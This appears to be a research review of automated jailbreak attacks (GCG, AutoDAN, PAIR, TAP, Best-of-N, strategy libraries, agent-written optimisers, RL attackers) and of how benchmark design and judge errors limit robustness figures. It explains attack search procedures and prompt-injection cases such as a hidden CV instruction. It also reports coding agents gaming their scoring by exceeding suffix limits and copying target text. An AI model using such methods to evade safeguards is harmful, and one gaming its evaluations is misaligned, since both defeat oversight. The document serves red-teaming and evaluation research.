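# Automated jailbreak generation, and how the diversity of attacks limits what robustness tests show

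## What does a jailbreak test measure?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer written requests. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Developers and outside researchers attack models to find such failures before others do, a practice called red teaming.

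People wrote the first attacks by hand, which is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench* that manual work cannot cover the range of situations a model may meet. Researchers have built many programs and models that write attacks automatically, so a test can now contain thousands of prompts. But if the prompts are all variations on one idea, a model can resist every one and still fail against an attack based on a different idea. How much a good score shows therefore depends on which kinds of attack the test included.

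### How models come to refuse

Before any safety training, a language model will continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage method. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI produces these by giving a model a sensitive request and the written policy for that kind of request, then using a second model to remove unsafe answers. The new model trains on the request and the answer without the policy text, so it learns to apply the policy from memory. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, scoring models grade them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

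For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the grade depended on whether the model had refused the right requests. This left it inconsistent. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 gives a full technical answer about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance, then refuses a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the grade to r = h × s, where h is the helpfulness of the answer and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal scores close to zero. The highest-scoring answer to a doubtful request is therefore often a partial one. This complicates testing, because someone has to decide how much help an answer can give before it counts as unsafe.

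### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. One group of these attacks uses inputs that the model can interpret but that look unlike anything in its safety training, so they do not trigger the refusals it learned.

A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions from a party without the authority to give them. According to NIST's glossary entry *prompt injection*, the attack exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text.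 The recruiter never sees the instruction, but the model receives it along with the recruiter's own, and nothing inside an LLM enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's restrictions, whereas in the CV case an outsider works against the user. The two can overlap, since a user may also try to override the instructions of whoever built the application. The tests below are about jailbreaks.

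### The parts of a test

A jailbreak test starts with a list of behaviours, which are harmful requests that the attacker tries to get the target to fulfil. The target is the model or complete system under attack, including any filters around it. AdvBench, one of the most used lists, contains about 500 harmful instructions and was introduced by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared its entries pair by pair and found that over 45% were near-identical to another entry, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, and each of those refusals also counts towards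 the score.

HarmBench, the list that Mazeika and colleagues compiled, has 510 behaviours, 110 of which come with an image. The team worked from the usage policies of four AI companies and tried to remove requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They set aside 100 behaviours for developing attacks and defences and kept 410 for the test, so that nobody tunes a method on the behaviours used to test it. HarmBench has fewer duplicates, which make up 16% of its entries at the 0.85 threshold.

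A list can also contain harmless requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that it included a question about how to use adult dating apps. An earlier study had reported that models complied with 31 to 52% of that set without any attack. When Golchin and Wetter put plain requests to ten models, average compliance was 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. A high compliance rate without an attack can mean that the model is unsafe or that the list is badly chosen, and the only way to tell is to read the list.

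The attacker is the person, program or model that produces the adversarial prompts. An attacker's abilities depend on its access, which has roughly three levels.

- With the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, an attacker can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a compliant answer more probable.
- With output probabilities, which some services return alongside the text, an attacker can see that a change has brought compliance closer even while the reply is still a refusal.
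- With text only, the attacker sends prompts and reads replies. This is the ordinary form of what NIST's *query access* entry defines. Such an attacker may still practise on a freely available model and hope for transfer, the success of an attack found on one model against another.

The attacker also has a budget of queries, computation or money, and its size varies greatly. GCG, the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the model's weights, and Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce a single prompt with it against a fairly small model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measure an attack's resource use in elapsed time and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including the tokens used by any helper model.

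The target also needs an exact description, including the operator's standing instructions, the degree of randomness in its replies and their maximum length. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum length could change results by up to 30% under the keyword-matching methods of earlier work, so they fixed it at 512 tokens.

Finally, a human or automated judge decides whether each response counts as a success. Xu and colleagues have the judge compare the response with the original harmful request, not the disguised version, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. The standard for success is usually lower than a newcomer would expect. Mazeika and colleagues require only a clear attempt, so a malicious program that does not run still counts. They reason that a test of safeguards should not give a model credit for incompetence. A successful attack in such a test may therefore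 have produced nothing usable.

Jailbreak tests report an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of behaviours on which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of ten behaviours and succeeds once on each, the ASR is 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name suggests the first, but published figures usually give some version of the second. In the rest of this section, ASR means the share of behaviours.

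### Why the figure is an upper bound

Take a test with n behaviours and a set of attacks A. The measured robustness of the target against A is

R(A) = 1 − (number of behaviours that at least one attack in A breaks) / n

The fraction in this formula is the union coverage of A. Adding an attack to A lowers R if the attack breaks behaviours that the earlier ones did not, and otherwise leaves R unchanged. R cannot rise, because the behaviours that the earlier attacks broke still count as broken.

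Let P be the set of all attacks that someone with the stated access and budget could try. Nobody can run all of P. Since A is part of P, R(P) ≤ R(A), and the two are equal only if A has broken every behaviour that any attack in P could break. With a correct judge, the measured value is therefore an upper bound on the target's robustness to all permitted attacks. One success proves that a behaviour can be broken, but after a failure, a different attack or another attempt at the same one might still succeed. NIST warns that evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

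The bound holds for a fixed target and a fixed list of harmful requests. If developers repair the model between two runs, R may well rise, because the second run has a different target. The bound also may not hold for requests outside the list. Giving attackers more access adds attacks to P and removes none, so a text-only result is also an upper bound for attackers who have the weights, though probably a loose one. P also includes attacks designed against the particular defence, unless the rules of the test exclude them.

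Zou and colleagues gave an early example of how much the bound can change. They tested GPT-3.5 on 388 behaviours, using strings of characters that GCG had found on open models. One string succeeded on 47.4% of the behaviours, and three strings joined into one succeeded on 79.6%. For 86.6% of the behaviours, at least one of the strings they tried succeeded. Measured robustness thus fell from 52.6% to 13.4% with no change to the model.

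A smaller, invented case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Three attackers try the same ten behaviours.

| Attacker | Behaviours broken | ASR | Measured robustness once this attacker joins the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 1, 6 | 20% | 40% |

Each attacker's ASR is the share of behaviours it breaks on its own. The mean ASR, 23%, is the chance of success for someone who picks an attacker and a behaviour at random. The highest, 30%, is the success rate of an adversary who must use one method throughout and knows which is best. Together, the attackers break six of the ten behaviours, so an adversary who can try all three methods on every behaviour succeeds on 60%. A developer who subtracts the mean from 100% and reports 77% robustness is assuming an adversary who makes one random attempt. Robustness is only 40% against an adversary who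 can try all three methods.

Attackers 1 and 3 have the same ASR, but attacker 3 adds only behaviour 6 to those the others had broken. If it had broken behaviours 1 and 2 instead, it would have added nothing, and if it had broken 6 and 7, the union would have reached 70%. Its ASR is 20% in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell from success rates alone whether several attackers together make a broad test or repeat the same narrow one.

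### When the judge is wrong

If no permitted attack can break behaviours 7 to 10, the true value of R(P) in the example is 40%. If the judge mistakes a harmless reply to number 7 for a success, the measured figure drops to 30%, which is below the true value and therefore no longer an upper bound. If the judge instead misses the success on number 6, the measured figure rises to 50%. This is still an upper bound, but it makes the model look safer than the test's own attacks showed it to be. A real judge makes both kinds of error, so a reader cannot tell whether the measured figure is above or below the true value.

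False alarms are especially damaging when a test counts a behaviour as broken if any attempt succeeds, because each attempt adds another chance of error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, 100 failed attempts on one behaviour produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Adding attacks would then lower measured robustness even if none of them worked.

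For a test with one attempt per behaviour, Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect as a formula:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the expected ASR is 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. The expected ASRs differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

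Errors of this size are common in practice. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. A rule that looks for set phrases had a false positive rate of 23%, and a small trained classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of real successes, but only 83.5% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Three general-purpose LLMs used as judges raised few false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the successes. At those rates, if 100 attacks succeeded, the classifier would flag about 117 responses and the least sensitive LLM would flag about seven.

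The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models. Four established judges agreed with the human labels little more often than chance. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, ranked strongest in one comparison but weakest after a correction for false alarms. The near-chance accuracy needs some caution because the team labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The sample is therefore good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about successful attacks that the first judge missed.

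Testers can keep the upper bound valid by having people check every behaviour that the judge marks as broken, which is a short list in most tests. Finding successful attacks that the judge missed takes more work, because people have to read a sample of the replies it marked as safe, which are far more numerous.

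## How do automated attackers search for prompts that work?

Most automated attackers repeat four steps. They propose a prompt, send it to the target, score the response and use the score to choose the next proposal. The loop ends when a judge accepts a response as a success or when the budget runs out. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the goal as

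find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q(P)

Here P is a prompt, R is a response drawn at random from the target's possible responses to P, and JUDGE returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure.

A judge of this kind scores almost every early attempt 0, so an attacker cannot tell which of two failed prompts came closer to working. The attacker therefore needs either a finer signal or a great many attempts. It also cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens. Every attacker tries a tiny part of that space, and which part depends on where it starts and how it changes a prompt from one attempt to the next.

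### Search and carrier

Two attackers can differ in how they find prompts or in what their prompts look like. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the search, which is the procedure that produces and selects prompts, from the carrier, which is the form in which a prompt packages the harmful request.

They distinguish four kinds of search:

- Single-pass construction builds one prompt by a fixed recipe, without a loop.
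- Stochastic sampling makes independent random variants and stops when one works.
- Stateful selection changes its approach between attempts, for example by going through a list of strategies, but ignores what the target replied.
- Victim-in-the-loop optimisation uses the target's responses to revise the prompt.

They also distinguish five kinds of carrier. Linguistic reframing rewords the request, for instance by changing its tense. A contextual wrapper places it in a story, a role or a document to analyse. A formal wrapper turns it into code, a database query or an equation. Obfuscation encodes it, so the model has to decode it. A multi-strategy carrier combines several of these.

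Fang and colleagues reimplemented 30 published attacks and gave each one both labels. Counting the attacks by label gives this table.

| Search | Reframing | Context | Formal | Obfuscation | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stateful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim-in-the-loop | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any search could in principle work with any carrier, but eight of the 20 combinations contain no attacks. Five of the six attacks that learn from the target's responses use stories, roles or similar contexts, and none of the six specialises in code or encodings. A tester who ran those five would use five search algorithms but only one kind of carrier. This matters because a carrier that breaks one model often fails on another, as Fang and colleagues found. The counts cover only the attacks selected by Fang and colleagues,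 who left out attacks that need the target's weights and took only papers that reported results on two particular lists of behaviours.

### Replacing one token at a time

GCG, the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long. During the search it replaces the judge with a quantity that the attacker can calculate from the model's weights. The attacker chooses an opening for the answer, a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it, and calculates the loss

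L = −log p(opening | request and suffix)

The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to answer. They had the opening repeat the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

Each step of the search works as follows.

1. The algorithm calculates the gradient of the loss. This gives a rough estimate, for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood in that position.
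2. For each of the 20 positions, it keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 possible replacements.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and calculates the exact loss for each.
4. It makes the replacement with the lowest loss and starts again.

A run of 500 steps therefore evaluates 256,000 candidate prompts. Small changes to the procedure can greatly affect how often it succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, is almost identical to GCG, but it picks one position before each step and considers replacements only there. AutoPrompt got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to produce 25% of the exact harmful strings it was tested on, while GCG succeeded on 88%.

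The same algorithm can look for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the losses for several requests and brings in a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. A suffix that Zou and colleagues found this way using 25 requests also worked on 84% of 100 new ones on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. Adding up losses over several models helps the suffix transfer to others, but longer searches can harm transfer. In one run, the loss on the models used in the search did not get worse, but success against other models rose during the first half and then declined because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the search models.

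GCG finds few attacks other than strings that no person would write. Its loss does not reward text that makes sense, so the suffix usually looks like gibberish. The search leaves the wording of the request unchanged and does not try stories, roles or encodings. It also needs the model's weights, so an attack on a closed model depends on a suffix found on another model transferring to it.

### Evolving a population of prompts

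Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, kept GCG's loss but searched among readable prompts. Their method is a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of candidates, keeps the best and recombines them. It starts from a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote. A language model rewrites this prompt many times to create the first population, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It scores each prompt by the probability of the agreeing opening, as GCG does.
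2. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and puts high-scoring words in place of their near-synonyms in other prompts.
3. It passes the highest-scoring prompts unchanged to the next generation.
4. It selects parents for the remaining places, with better chances for higher scores, and swaps sentences between them.
5. It has the language model reword some of the results.

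The search stops when the model's response contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or after a fixed number of rounds. It doesn't need gradients, but it does need the probability that the model starts its response with a chosen opening. Many commercial services do not return that probability, so the attacker usually needs a copy of the model. The search took about 12 minutes per prompt on a data-centre processor.

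Readable prompts pass filters that stop GCG. When Liu and colleagues put a filter for improbable text in front of Llama-2, GCG's ASR fell from 43% of behaviours to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 66%. But AutoDAN's results depend heavily on its starting point. The handwritten prompt alone worked for 3% of behaviours on Llama-2. A basic version of the genetic algorithm reached 28% when it started from a plain instruction to answer everything, and 42% when it started from the handwritten jailbreak. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the population of prompts close to that jailbreak because it had already worked elsewhere. AutoDAN thus thoroughly explores variations on one known jailbreak, and a test that uses only AutoDAN leaves other ideas untried.

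*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a recent successor, needs only the target's text. A small open model running on a consumer graphics card writes 24 variants of a seed prompt, and another small model judges the target's responses. If no variant succeeds, the system sorts the refusals into six types, such as ethical objections and claims of inability. Each type has a ranked list of strategies to try next, and the writing model uses one of them to rewrite the best prompts. In a step called semantic crossover, it also identifies what each of two or three good prompts does well and writes a new prompt that combines them. The writing model then reviews the new prompts and discards the weak ones before the target receives any. The three best prompts of each generation carry over unchanged to the next.

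REPRO reached a 100% ASR on all 36 models in the study. In the runs with surviving logs, it needed a median of 24 queries per behaviour, which is the size of the first population. It therefore succeeded on more than half of these behaviours before any evolution took place. Up to eight of the first 24 prompts could come from attacks that had worked on earlier behaviours, so later searches benefited from earlier queries. Harder behaviours took many more queries, up to 5,589, and raised the mean over all the logged behaviours to 161.

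Alotaibi and Ahmed also removed parts of the system one at a time, with no stored attacks and at most 100 rounds per behaviour. On GPT-4o-mini, the full system succeeded on all 50 behaviours, as did the version without refusal analysis. The system succeeded on 45 without crossover and 44 when it chose strategies at random. These results come from single runs, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that combining ideas through crossover helped on the harder behaviours, but give no evidence that analysing refusals helped.

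The 100% figure may also overstate the attack's success, because the judge that ends the search also decides the reported result, so the search can succeed by finding the judge's mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 judge a sample of 365 replies again. According to their table, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 replies that the original judge had accepted. Their text, however, describes GPT-4 as the more lenient judge. The table is more likely to be right, because they aimed for a sample in which the original judge had accepted about 70% of the replies, and only the table's labels come close to that share.

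REPRO can reach more carriers than AutoDAN because its strategies range from authority claims to encodings. But it stops at the first success, so its results show that at least one prompt works for each behaviour, not how many other kinds of prompt would have worked.

### Rewriting after each refusal

Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, a method in which one language model attacks another. The attacker receives the harmful goal and instructions for using logical argument, appeal to authority or role play. It writes a prompt, the target responds and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the prompt, response and score go into the attacker's conversation, and the attacker assesses what went wrong before writing a new version. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, without the earlier attempts.

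PAIR needs only text from the target. Its more detailed feedback comes from the wording of the refusal, which the attacker model can interpret much as a person would. The attacker model's conversation grows but its weights stay fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes an attacker's weights.

An attacker can divide a fixed number of queries among many short conversations or a few long ones. For PAIR, Chao and colleagues found that many short ones worked well. They settled on up to 30 conversations per behaviour, each with a first prompt and at most two revisions, for a maximum of 90 queries. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 behaviours, with an average of ten queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56%, with about 256,000 queries. These query counts are not directly comparable, because GCG sends its queries to the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can notice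 or block them. PAIR mostly failed on the better-defended models of 2023, succeeding on 4% of behaviours with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR to a branching search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes several new versions of every prompt that is still in the running. An evaluator model discards versions that seem unlikely to work before they cost a query. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores its answers. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the procedure as a beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of candidates at each level of a tree. In that notation, the next set of prompts is

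S(t+1) = the W prompts with the highest scores r, where 0 ≤ r ≤ 10

and a score of 10 counts as a successful attack. The scale gives the search the finer signal that a yes-or-no judge lacks, because a partly helpful answer scores higher than a flat refusal.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested branching and pruning separately. Without branching, the attack produced only one new version per round, and its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore finds more jailbreaks, while pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. These results are for older models, and when Fang and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-5.1, it elicited none of the target behaviours.

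Both methods produce fluent prompts like those a persuasive person might write. They rarely produce unnatural strings or elaborate encodings, because their instructions steer the attacker model towards argument and role play. TAP's pruning can narrow the search further. New prompts resemble the ones they were revised from, so after a few rounds all W prompts that TAP keeps may be variants of one early success, and a different idea that scored slightly lower at first may have been dropped.

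### Random variation with many draws

Best-of-N drops the update step. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly alter the characters in a harmful request by changing capitals, shuffling letters and adding noise, while keeping it legible. They send the altered request, have a model judge the response and repeat with a new random alteration until an attempt succeeds or they reach N attempts. For requests in images they vary features such as the font and background, and for spoken requests they vary features such as speed and pitch. Because they make so many attempts, they checked every apparent success by hand.

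The method needs only the model's text replies, and each attempt is independent of earlier ones. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 78% of 159 HarmBench behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% for a single plain request. Many of the successes came early in the sampling. Hughes and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and give an attack success rate of 50%.

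Part of this success comes from randomness in the target's replies, since even an unaltered request sometimes gets through after enough attempts. Hughes and colleagues measured this effect by sending plain requests 500 times. On the three models they compared, random alterations raised the attack success rate to between 3.5 and 22 times the rate for plain requests. They also reported that success grows roughly as a power law with the number of attempts, which *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes.

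*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) separates an automated attack into an encoding, which turns the request into a prompt, and a search, which draws N samples and keeps the first success. The samples count as N separate attempts only if the encoding or the target's behaviour varies between them. Sending a fixed prompt 10,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply counts as one attempt.

Best-of-N tries many versions of a request that differ only in their misspellings, so it never produces a new argument, story or format, however large N becomes. An attacker can add one of these separately, which makes the search much faster. When Hughes and colleagues placed the request after a long series of example exchanges, a technique called many-shot jailbreaking, the number of draws needed for a 74% ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

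### Libraries of strategies

PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N start afresh with each behaviour, while other attackers reuse what worked before. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe AutoDAN-Turbo as an agent that discovers strategies on its own and collects them in a library across sessions. Its published attack success rate on HarmBench ranged from 37% on Llama-2 to 98% on Mistral-7B, so a growing library did not remove the differences between targets.

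REPRO's library shows how such a system can choose between old and new strategies. It gives each strategy a weight:

w = 0.4 × p × (1 + c) + 0.4 × r + 0.2 × √(log N / n)

Here p is the strategy's estimated success rate, c is the average score of the prompts it has produced, and r measures how well it matches the analysis of the latest failure. N is the number of times the system has used any strategy, and n is the number of times it has used this one. The last term gives a bonus to strategies the system has rarely used. If N is 1,000, a strategy used 100 times gets a bonus of about 0.05, while one used once gets about 0.53, which can outweigh a good record. The system shows the writing model only about eight strategies at a time, and is more likely to choose those with higher weights.

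The library can also grow. When the analysis of a failure recommends a strategy the library lacks, the writing model creates it and the system stores it for later runs. REPRO's library grew this way from 37 handwritten strategies to 58. Alotaibi and Ahmed put all 21 additions in a single family for machine-written strategies, so the total does not show how many additions differ in kind from the original 37.

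New strategies can also come from research papers. AutoRedTeamer, a 2025 system, has one agent that reads new papers and implements the attacks they propose, and another that selects attacks using a record of past results. Fang and colleagues built their 30 attacks in a similar way. A planning model turns a paper into a specification, a coding model writes the program, and an auditing model compares the program with the specification line by line until nothing is missing. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. A test suite can therefore include a new attack within an hour of its publication, though the reproduced attack may succeed less often than the original.

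A library can cover carriers that no single search would find from its own starting point. It is limited to ideas that people have published or that the writing model can invent. Selection by past success also favours strategies that worked on earlier targets. If a new target is vulnerable only to a strategy with a poor record, the bonus for rare use has to get that strategy tried before the budget runs out.

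### Agents that write attack algorithms

In all these methods, people designed the algorithm and the computer used it to find prompts. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that write the algorithm itself. An agent receives the code of more than 30 published GCG-style attacks, their results and a program that tests new methods with a fixed amount of computation. It then repeatedly reads the existing methods and results, writes a new method, runs it and uses the outcome to plan the next one. Most experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the company's coding tool. The objective was the same kind of loss that GCG uses, so the agents needed the target's weights.

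One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to find a 30-token suffix that makes the classifier label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method succeeded on 48% of these requests, while methods from two separate runs of the agent reached 75% and 80%.

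The losses help explain the difference. On the practice request, the best published method had a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the agent's method in the stronger of the two runs. On the new requests, the published method's loss was 0.91 and the loss for the agent's method was 0.23, so the agent's method was better at finding suffixes for requests it had not been tuned on.

In a second experiment, the agent had to make small open models produce random sequences of ten tokens, so a method could succeed only by being a good optimiser. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a program that tunes settings automatically, to run 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The best tuned method had a loss of 2.45 on new sequences, while the agent's best method had a loss of 0.26 after 100 experiments in total. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, did about as well as Claude,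 while GPT-5.5 improved only slightly on the best tuned method.

The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. On 50 harmless tasks, the attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of doing what the user asked. The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. Making a model output one harmless word is easier than getting detailed harmful help from it, so the result is better evidence of the optimiser's strength than of the damage an attacker could do.

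The agents mostly recombined known components, and *Claudini* reports no fundamental algorithmic novelty. Claude's best method for random sequences merged two of its earlier variants, both built from published techniques. Claude then made 46 more versions that changed only the settings, and one of these became the winner. The more original ideas were ways to escape when a search gets stuck, such as replacing a few tokens at random after a period without progress. The best variant with this feature reached a loss of 0.37 on the practice sequences, compared with 0.12 for the recombined method. In the classifier experiment, the 80% method did include an escape step that Claude had added, but this was iterated local search, a textbook optimisation technique.

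The agents did much better when they had more earlier work to build on. Claude's best loss on the practice sequences was 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Claude and Kimi also arrived independently at the same basic idea, which the researchers suspect is a local optimum, meaning that small changes cannot improve it but a better solution may exist elsewhere. They think the design of the loop may be partly responsible, because the agents had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a human researcher can try out half-finished ones. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

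The agents also exploited the scoring. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each run from the previous best answer. The loss on the practice request fell sharply, but the methods did not work better on new requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the required sequence into the starting prompt. This method gave the lowest loss in the experiment, but it did worse than the best tuned published method against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison. Both shortcuts would have looked like progress if the researchers had scored only the practice task, but tests on unseen requests and models exposed them.

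*Claudini* argues that any new defence should have to withstand attacks of this kind before anyone believes claims about its robustness. That would make tests with access to the weights much more demanding but no broader, because every method the agents wrote still produces a short string of tokens to add to a fixed request. These methods search the same part of the prompt space as GCG more thoroughly, but they don't try arguments, stories or code.

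## Why do trained attackers repeat themselves, and what makes them vary?

A trained attacker's weights change as it learns which prompts work, unlike those of the attacker models in PAIR and TAP. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards the model can write an attack in one pass. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.05 seconds per attack for their trained attacker, compared with 2.6 seconds for Crescendo, in which a general-purpose model steers a conversation towards the harmful request. However, a trained attacker tends to produce near-copies of one successful attack, a problem called mode collapse.

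### Training on success alone

Perez and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). As Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, describe it, the attacker writes a prompt x, the target gives a response y, and a classifier scores how harmful the response is. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. The training maximises

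E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(y) is the classifier's score, π is the attacker's probability distribution over prompts, and π_ref is that distribution before training. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It penalises gibberish because the original model would rarely write it.

An invented example shows why the first term leads to collapse. Strategy A breaks behaviours 1 to 6 out of ten, and strategy B breaks behaviours 5 to 9. If the attacker chooses A with probability p and attacks a random behaviour, its expected success rate is

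0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

Every increase in p raises this figure, so the best value is p = 1. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^0.1, or about 1.105. An attacker that starts with even odds chooses A 88% of the time after 20 steps and 99.3% after 50. By then its success rate has risen from 55% to almost 60%, but it has nearly stopped using the only strategy that breaks behaviours 7, 8 and 9.

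An attacker can collapse onto one strategy even when another works equally well. If strategies A and B each succeeded half the time, the expected reward would be 0.5 however often the attacker chose A. A lucky run with A would make it choose A more often, and the reward would not push it back towards B. Its wording can collapse in the same way, because a change in the weights that favours one prompt also favours similar prompts.

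The KL penalty slows the collapse, but it also preserves prompts that fail. In the example, the optimal odds of A over B are e^(0.1/β), so A gets 99.3% of the probability at β = 0.02 but only 73% at β = 0.1. If the original model instead used strategy A in one prompt out of 1,000 and otherwise wrote prompts that always fail, the trained attacker would still write failing prompts 71% of the time at β = 0.1. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β, and none gave both high success and high diversity.

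Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the collapse on GPT-4 Turbo in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker trained with Perez's method succeeded with 96% of its prompts but scored 0.02 for diversity, where 0 means all prompts are alike. Before training, the same attacker succeeded with 1% of its prompts and scored 0.24 for diversity.

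Testing with only a collapsed attacker can also make other models look safe. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker against Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with a plain reinforcement-learning algorithm. It wrote almost identical prompts, and 98% of them drew a toxic response. The same prompts succeeded 91% of the time against Mistral-7B but never against the nine other models tested.

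### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of bonus to the objective:

E[R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E log π(x) + Σ λ_i B_i(x)]

The λ_E term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. Each B_i is a novelty reward, which falls as x becomes more similar to prompts the attacker wrote earlier in training. One novelty reward compares word sequences and the other compares meaning.

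In the two-strategy example, suppose each strategy's payoff falls by 0.2 times its share of past prompts. The payoffs are then equal when A has a 75% share, since 0.6 − 0.15 and 0.5 − 0.05 are both 0.45. The attacker keeps using B because A's larger penalty for repetition cancels its higher initial payoff.

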